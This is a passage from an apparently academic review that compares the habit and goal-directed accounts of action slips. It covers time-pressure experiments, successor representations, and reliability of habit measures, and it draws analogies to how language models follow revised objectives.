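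Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Thinking Past the Answer* that a model can reach a correct answer and then replace it with a wrong one. Like Kou and colleagues, they made the model answer partway through a single line of reasoning, here after every step, which avoids differences between runs. On questions about images, models reached the correct answer but ended with a wrong one in 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of free-form cases.

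Some of those early correct answers may have been luck. A model that guessed independently among four options at ten points would be right at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck would have produced more of these cases in the multiple-choice questions than in the other format, but there were fewer. The argument is reasonable, but the two formats contained different questions, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to change its answer.

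Counting a question as a sign of habit whenever the model gives the old response at any budget would cause the same problem. If a model gives the old response by chance 10% of the time, and its answers at six budgets are independent, 47% of questions will produce at least one old response. Researchers should instead calculate the excess separately at each budget, across all the questions.

Reporting only the budget with the largest excess also exaggerates the result. If the true excess is zero at all six budgets and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, the largest estimate will still average about 5 points. A researcher can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the budget and another to measure the excess. The unchanged questions can guide the choice because they show the smallest budget at which the model can answer reliably.

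## When the gap and the habit come apart

Even a well-scored gap can have a cause other than habit. The new rule may take longer to work out, and the old response may be the first step in doing so.

Suppose a model has learned to label words A, B, C or D, and the new rule is to answer with the next letter instead. For a word it learned to label B, the model has to recall B and then move to C. If the experimenter cuts it off after the first step, it answers B. It recalls the labels of heavily practised words sooner, so it gives more old labels for those words, and these old labels disappear with a larger budget. A habit should produce the same pattern, but this model was following the new rule.

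A rule that doesn't build on the old labels avoids the problem. If the new label depends only on the length of the word, cutting the calculation short shouldn't favor the old label, but a habit would still produce it.

Hardwick's participants might also have found the new key by first recalling the old one and then remembering the swap. After minimal practice, they responded only slightly more slowly to swapped symbols than to unchanged ones, which leaves little time for an extra step. After four days of practice, the delay was much longer, so an extra step is possible. Recalling the old key first would also explain why the old and new responses seemed to speed up by the same amount between four and 20 days of practice, although general practice at the task could have sped up both.

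The old response can also be the best guess. Hardwick's experiment changed the correct key for two of the four symbols. If someone has recognised a symbol and recalled its old key, but hasn't yet recalled whether that key changed, the old key has a 50% chance of being right. The other three keys share the remaining 50%.

An experimenter can test for this by changing more of the items. If 90% of them change, the old key is right only 10% of the time, so a sensible guesser should start to avoid it, while a habit should persist. Penalizing old responses more than other mistakes is a similar test for people who have decided to rely on what they know best when rushed. The experimenter would need to check which wrong keys people press, because Adkins and Lee found that reward also makes people prepare the correct response faster.

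### Acting on an old belief

Some psychologists think that even genuine action slips are goal-directed. *A Goal-Directed Account of Action Slips* (Buabang, Koester and colleagues, 2021 preprint, journal version 2023) attributes slips to people's reliance on old beliefs about what leads to what (contingencies). *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?* (Köster, 2021), a conference talk on the same proposal, locates the error in how people retrieve this information from memory.

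In the borrowed car, for example, the driver wants to change gear and works out which hand will reach the gear stick, but first thinks of the answer that was right for the old car. On the habit account, the driver's seat and the road ahead trigger the movement without the driver thinking about what it will achieve.

The proposal is easier to test than the general claim that every action pursues some goal, because it implies that people who slip also expect the old outcome at that moment. Researchers have since replicated Hardwick's experiment and run two more in which they measured what outcomes people expected under time pressure. People made mistakes about the outcomes as well as the responses, particularly when they had the least time.

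The goal-directed account predicts this, but the result doesn't show that the mistaken expectations caused the slips. Practice could have strengthened two separate associations, one from the symbol to the key and one from the symbol to the outcome, and both could come to mind too early.

Critics who reanalysed Buabang's data found cases that the account has trouble explaining, in which participants correctly repeated well-practised responses while reporting the wrong goals. If they had been acting on those goals, they should have pressed different keys. These cases are evidence against the account but do not refute it, because participants can misreport their goals. The critics also argue that the original analysis of how expectations lead to slips overlooked the stimulus's direct influence on the response.

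Another reply is that having an old belief is not enough to cause slips. Hardwick's participants knew the old mapping after minimal practice, yet they did not fall back on it more often than chance. In *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning*, people made more slips as they practiced, with an increase of about 7 out of a possible 33 within the first session and 4 within the second.

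Defenders of the goal-directed account can answer that practice makes old beliefs quicker to retrieve. The account then predicts the same time course as the habit account, with old responses becoming more frequent and then less frequent as preparation time increases. Practice effects and time courses are good evidence against guessing and against a new rule that is merely slow, but they are consistent with both a practised response and a practised belief.

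The evidence on practice is also mixed. *Action Slips*, a conference paper, reports that slips appeared after even brief training and disappeared in a version of the experiment that devalued the outcome. The paper treats both results as a challenge to the idea that stimulus-response links cause slips. The devaluation result is the weaker challenge, because devaluation tests often miss habits that remapping tests reveal. The slips after brief training are harder to explain by such links, unless people form them much faster than most theories of habit assume.

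### A fast policy that follows a changed goal

The difference between an old response and an old belief matters for AI systems, because a system with an old belief may still respond immediately when its goal changes. An agent with a successor representation, which Carvalho and colleagues describe, is an example. Applied to an action *a* instead of a situation, its formula is

value(*a*) = sum over all states *s* of M(*a*, *s*) × R(*s*)

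M(*a*, *s*) is how often the agent expects to visit state *s* after taking action *a*, with later visits counting for less, and R(*s*) is the reward there.

Suppose going left takes an agent to state X and going right takes it to state Y, and the episode then ends. M is 1 for left and X, 1 for right and Y, and 0 for the other two combinations. X is worth 10 points and Y is worth 2. This table shows what the agent calculates if its stored predictions stay the same while its surroundings or rewards change:

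| Change | Rewards at X and Y | Calculated value of left and right | True value of left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| X loses its value | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Left and right swap destinations | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 | 2 and 10 |

When X loses its value, the agent switches to right at its next choice, without planning or further experience. When the destinations swap, however, it keeps going left. If each trip corrects a tenth of the remaining error, the calculated value of left after *n* trips is 2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ, which is always more than the 2 points the agent still expects from going right. Like the model-free commuter, an agent that always picks the higher value therefore never tries right, which is now the better option.

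The lost reward corresponds to outcome devaluation, and the swapped destinations correspond to remapping. A system that used a successor representation for quick choices and planned properly when it had time would show a budget gap under remapping but not under devaluation. Under remapping, its fast policy would still choose actions to achieve the current goal, but it would rely on outdated predictions of where those actions lead.

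Rafei and colleagues found roughly this difference between the two tests in people. That is weak evidence that people use successor representations, because withholding a response may be a less sensitive test than switching to another one. Luque's and Hennessy's teams also found signs of habit after outcomes changed in value, and a pure successor representation wouldn't produce those signs.

A gap under remapping is therefore not enough to show that a fast policy fails to adjust to revised objectives. The experimenter also needs to change the value of the outcomes, keep the actions that produce them the same, and require an active response. If the fast policy adjusts to the new values but not to the new mapping, its errors come from outdated information about which actions produce which outcomes, not from a failure to track the goal.

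Even a successor representation can mishandle some reward changes, because it predicts what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as before. Suppose going north leads to a crossroads with a café on one side and a park on the other, and going south leads to a shop worth 3 points. The agent has always gone north and then to the café, so it expects never to visit the park. If the café then falls to 0 points and the park rises to 10, the agent calculates 0 for north and 3 for south, and goes to the shop instead of the park.

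With more planning, the agent would go north to the park, so its fast and slow choices differ. But its old response was also to go north, so the fast choice is not the old response. Counting every mistake under a small budget as a sign of habit would misclassify this agent. Counting only old responses avoids that error.

Successor representations store a prediction for every state, which is impractical when there are very many states. Successor features instead predict how much of certain features the agent will encounter. In Carvalho and colleagues' example, an agent knows how to open a fridge, which contains an apple and milk, and a drawer, which contains a fork and a knife. The current task is a list of weights, one for each feature. For "get milk", the weight on milk is 1 and the others are 0, so opening the fridge scores 1 and opening the drawer scores 0. If the task changes to getting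 a knife, the weights change and opening the drawer immediately scores higher.

The goal is an input here, like a new instruction in a language model's prompt. The agent can also store predictions for several policies and choose the action with the highest value under any of them. If its predictions are accurate and the new task is a weighted combination of the tasks it trained on, the agent will do at least as well as it would with any one of those policies.

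A system can have an input for the goal without using it, as Liu and colleagues found when they removed the task description. But a fast policy that does use its goal input can follow a revised objective as well with a small budget as with a large one. In that case, finding no gap between the two budgets is correct, and the evidence is that the fast policy gives the new response.

### A habit that survives deliberation

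If the old response is equally common at every budget, the missing gap does not rule out a habit. The planning agent described earlier, which had an outdated value network, gave the old response more often with a long search than with none, so an experimenter who looked only for a positive gap would have wrongly concluded that it had no habit.

Reasoning can have the same effect if it is a trained routine. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model people as systems that continue patterns, much as language models continue text. In their theory, a single network, rather than separate fast and slow systems, produces both immediate answers and long chains of thought, which differ in how many steps the network takes before it stops.

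They illustrate this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but a longer chain of reasoning that sets up the two equations gives 5 cents. On their account, the puzzle brings several incompatible continuations to mind, which a person experiences as conflict. They describe deliberation as "a specific, learned habit of thought" for settling on one of them.

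People learn such habits by repetition, like other habits. Someone who has often inferred "the ground is wet" from "if it's raining, the ground is wet" and "it's raining" will eventually do so automatically. Skipping a difficult step, or choosing an answer first and finding reasons for it afterwards, can become automatic too.

Leibo and colleagues take their example of reasoning that defends a default from experiments by Kahan and colleagues. Participants saw a table of results in which the raw numbers suggested one conclusion and the correct ratios suggested the opposite. When the table was about gun control, people's politics affected how they read it, and being good with numbers could make this worse. Leibo and colleagues write out a possible chain of thought for such a person, who accepts the comfortable conclusion, calculates the ratios, finds that they contradict it, and then thinks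 of a reason why the ratios don't apply.

This person would give the default answer with a small budget because it came first, and with a large budget because they had argued themselves back to it. They might have given the right answer in between, just after calculating the ratios. Comparing the smallest and largest budgets would show no gap.

Leibo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, who had people make moral judgments while their attention was on another task. People stopped producing justifications but made the same judgments. If the justifications had caused the judgments, people should have judged differently without them.

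The theory also predicts that when a newly learned rule conflicts with a pattern built in by repetition, the pattern usually takes precedence, and reflection does little to change it. Leibo and colleagues compare this to language models, where changing the network's weights is a more robust way to get a behaviour than asking for it in the prompt. By this comparison, a revised objective in a prompt should have less influence than a habit trained into the weights.

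Leibo and colleagues' argument is about people, and the chain of thought about gun control is an invented illustration. Still, the argument suggests a possible explanation for why some language models make more errors when they think longer, as Jang and colleagues found. But if long reasoning sometimes corrects the default and sometimes defends it, a theory needs to predict which will happen. Leibo and colleagues do this only partly, by linking defensive reasoning to a person's identity.

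A learned routine also differs from a habit in the sense used here. Long division is a learned routine that people can carry out without much thought, but it gives the right answer for numbers they have never divided before. Reasoning is a habit in this sense only if it keeps leading to the old response after the objective changes.

Researchers could test this by exchanging reasoning between two copies of a language model, one trained heavily on the old rule and one trained lightly. Both copies would reason about the same question under the new rule, then answer it once after reading their own reasoning and once after reading the other's. If the heavily trained copy gives the new response after the other copy's reasoning but the old response after its own, its own reasoning is bringing back the old response. If it gives the old response both times, the habit affects its final answer whichever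 reasoning it reads.

### Habits and goals before the same deadline

Two experiments with a fixed deadline suggest that the habit and goal-directed systems both influence even fast responses, so speed alone may not be enough to attribute a response to one system.

In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023) had 100 people press one of four keys to match the position of a target on the screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which participants weren't told about. The order was random in the others. Participants completed 14 blocks of 480 trials over two days.

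On about 15% of trials, two targets appeared and people could choose between them. Two of the four positions paid a point 80% of the time and the other two paid 20% of the time. The experimenters told people which positions were better and asked them to choose those. In the sequence blocks, one of the two targets was always the next one in the sequence, so the practised key was sometimes the better choice and sometimes the worse one. This table shows how often people chose the better target:

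| Day | Practised key was better | Random order | Practised key was worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85.5% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Two | 90.7% | 84.0% | 68.1% |

By the second day, practice with the sequence raised the share of good choices by about 7 percentage points when the sequence agreed with the goal and lowered it by about 16 when the two conflicted. Even when they conflicted, people still chose the better target about two-thirds of the time within 600 milliseconds, taking less than 400 on average.

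When both targets paid well, people chose the practised key 50.1% of the time, which is chance. When both paid badly, they chose it 64.2% of the time and took about 415 milliseconds, compared with about 370 for the other pairs. The researchers had expected the practised sequence to matter most when the two targets were equally good, because following it would have been a quick way to decide.

Frölich and colleagues speculate that the goal-directed system first works alone on a choice between equal rewards, and draws on the habit only when time is running out. Whatever the explanation, people responded about as fast when choosing between two good targets as when practice conflicted with reward, yet practice influenced only the second kind of choice. Response speed is therefore a poor guide to how much habit contributed.

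Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, repeated the experiment with 60 people and a revised version of the task. They also fitted models in which reward and repetition jointly determine each choice. The simplest of these is

P(better target) = σ(θ_Q × ΔQ + θ_R × ΔR)

ΔQ is how much more reward the person has learned to expect from the better target. ΔR is the difference in how often each key has followed the previous two key presses, so it grows with repetition whether or not the presses earned a reward. The two θ values are the weights on reward and repetition, and σ turns the total into a probability.

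Suppose reward contributes 2 to the total and repetition contributes 1 in whichever direction the sequence points. The person chooses the better target 95% of the time when the two agree (a total of 3), 88% when there is no sequence (2) and 73% when they conflict (1). The habit has the same influence on every conflict trial, so the 27% error rate on those trials is not the share on which the habit took over.

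In the replacement model that Hardwick used, by contrast, each response comes from either the habit or the goal, depending on which is ready. An error rate at a single deadline can't distinguish the two models. The full time course might, but Frölich and Wagner used the same deadline throughout, so neither experiment measured a budget gap.

Another of Wagner's models lets people weaken the habit's influence when it conflicts with the goal. If this adds 0.5 to the total in the example, the person errs on 18% of conflict trials instead of 27%, even though the habit is the same. An experimenter who looked only at errors would conclude that the person had a weaker habit.

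Substantial evidence favored this model over the simple one for 30 of the 60 participants, while the evidence favored the simple model for 7. Across the group, the difference between the two models was small compared with its uncertainty. The evidence that repetition matters at all was stronger, since models with a repetition term clearly fitted better than models without one. Wagner and colleagues put the share of people who adjust their habits at about 50% in some parts of their paper and 60% in others, and the participant counts support the lower figure.

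These people don't seem to have been more capable or motivated than the rest. They were no younger on average, and they gave less weight to reward on the second day.

Wagner and colleagues then used a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence from a starting point until it reaches the threshold for one of two responses. When the practised key was the better choice, the starting point moved towards it, as if people had leaned that way before the targets appeared. When the practised key was the worse choice, the starting point hardly changed, but evidence for the better target built up more slowly. They suggest that people prepare to use the habit where it helps and deal with the conflict only once it arises.

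People can evidently exert some control within a 600-millisecond deadline. If they can weaken a habit that quickly, a rushed test measures the weakened habit, and even a strong habit may produce only a small gap.

The experiments share a limitation. The better positions stayed the same across both days, so people also practised choosing them, in around a thousand two-target trials, and the supposedly goal-directed choice may have become partly habitual. The objective also never changed, so the experiments show how a practised sequence interferes with a stable goal. Reversing the better and worse positions at the end would show whether people were tracking the rewards or had learned to favour two of the keys.

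### Whether measures of habit agree

If the errors people make when rushed reflect the strength of their habits, people who make many of them should also look habitual on other tests. Luque and colleagues proposed one such test in *Measuring habit formation through goal-directed response switching* (2020). It measures the switch cost, the extra time people take to respond correctly when the correct response conflicts with the one they practised.

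Martínez-López and colleagues compared the two measures in the preprint *Assessing the Validity Evidence for Habit Measures Based on Time Pressure*. The same people completed four days of training on the forced-response task and four days on a devaluation task that measures switch costs. Both measures had good reliability, meaning that each ranked people consistently. But the measures were not associated, so people who made many habitual errors in one task were no more likely than others to have a large switch cost in the other.

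Good reliability makes it harder to blame noise for this result. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

With reliabilities of 0.8, for example, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.4. Random error would weaken it only a little.

Differences in control could explain why errors and switch costs don't correlate. A strong habit should increase both. Someone who is good at suppressing habits will make fewer errors, but may need extra time to do it, which increases the switch cost. If people differ in both habit strength and control, the two effects could cancel out. The tasks also differ in whether the mapping or the value of an outcome changes, and people may form habits of different strength in each.

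Within a single task, different signs of practice are correlated. In Frölich's experiment, people who gained more speed from the repeating sequence also tended to be more influenced by it when choosing between two targets, with a correlation of 0.54 on the second day. Wagner's team found a correlation of 0.65. The measures seem to reflect how well someone learned that particular sequence, which doesn't necessarily predict how easily they form other habits.

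Some tests may measure goal-directed control more than habit. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* argues this about a slips-of-action task, in which people get fairly little training and must withhold responses for devalued outcomes. It cites a correlation of 0.61 between people's knowledge of which response led to which outcome and their performance on the task. In another study it cites, the condition of the brain network for goal-directed control accounted for 50% of the variation in scores, compared with 23% to 34% for the network associated with habits.

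Hardwick's comparison between practice conditions avoids much of this difficulty because the same people, with the same general abilities, did both versions. Ranking people or AI models by the size of their gaps doesn't avoid it. One language model may have a larger gap than another because it learned the old rule more thoroughly, or because it is worse at applying any new rule with little compute. Comparing each model with a lightly trained copy of itself, on more than one task, would help separate these explanations.
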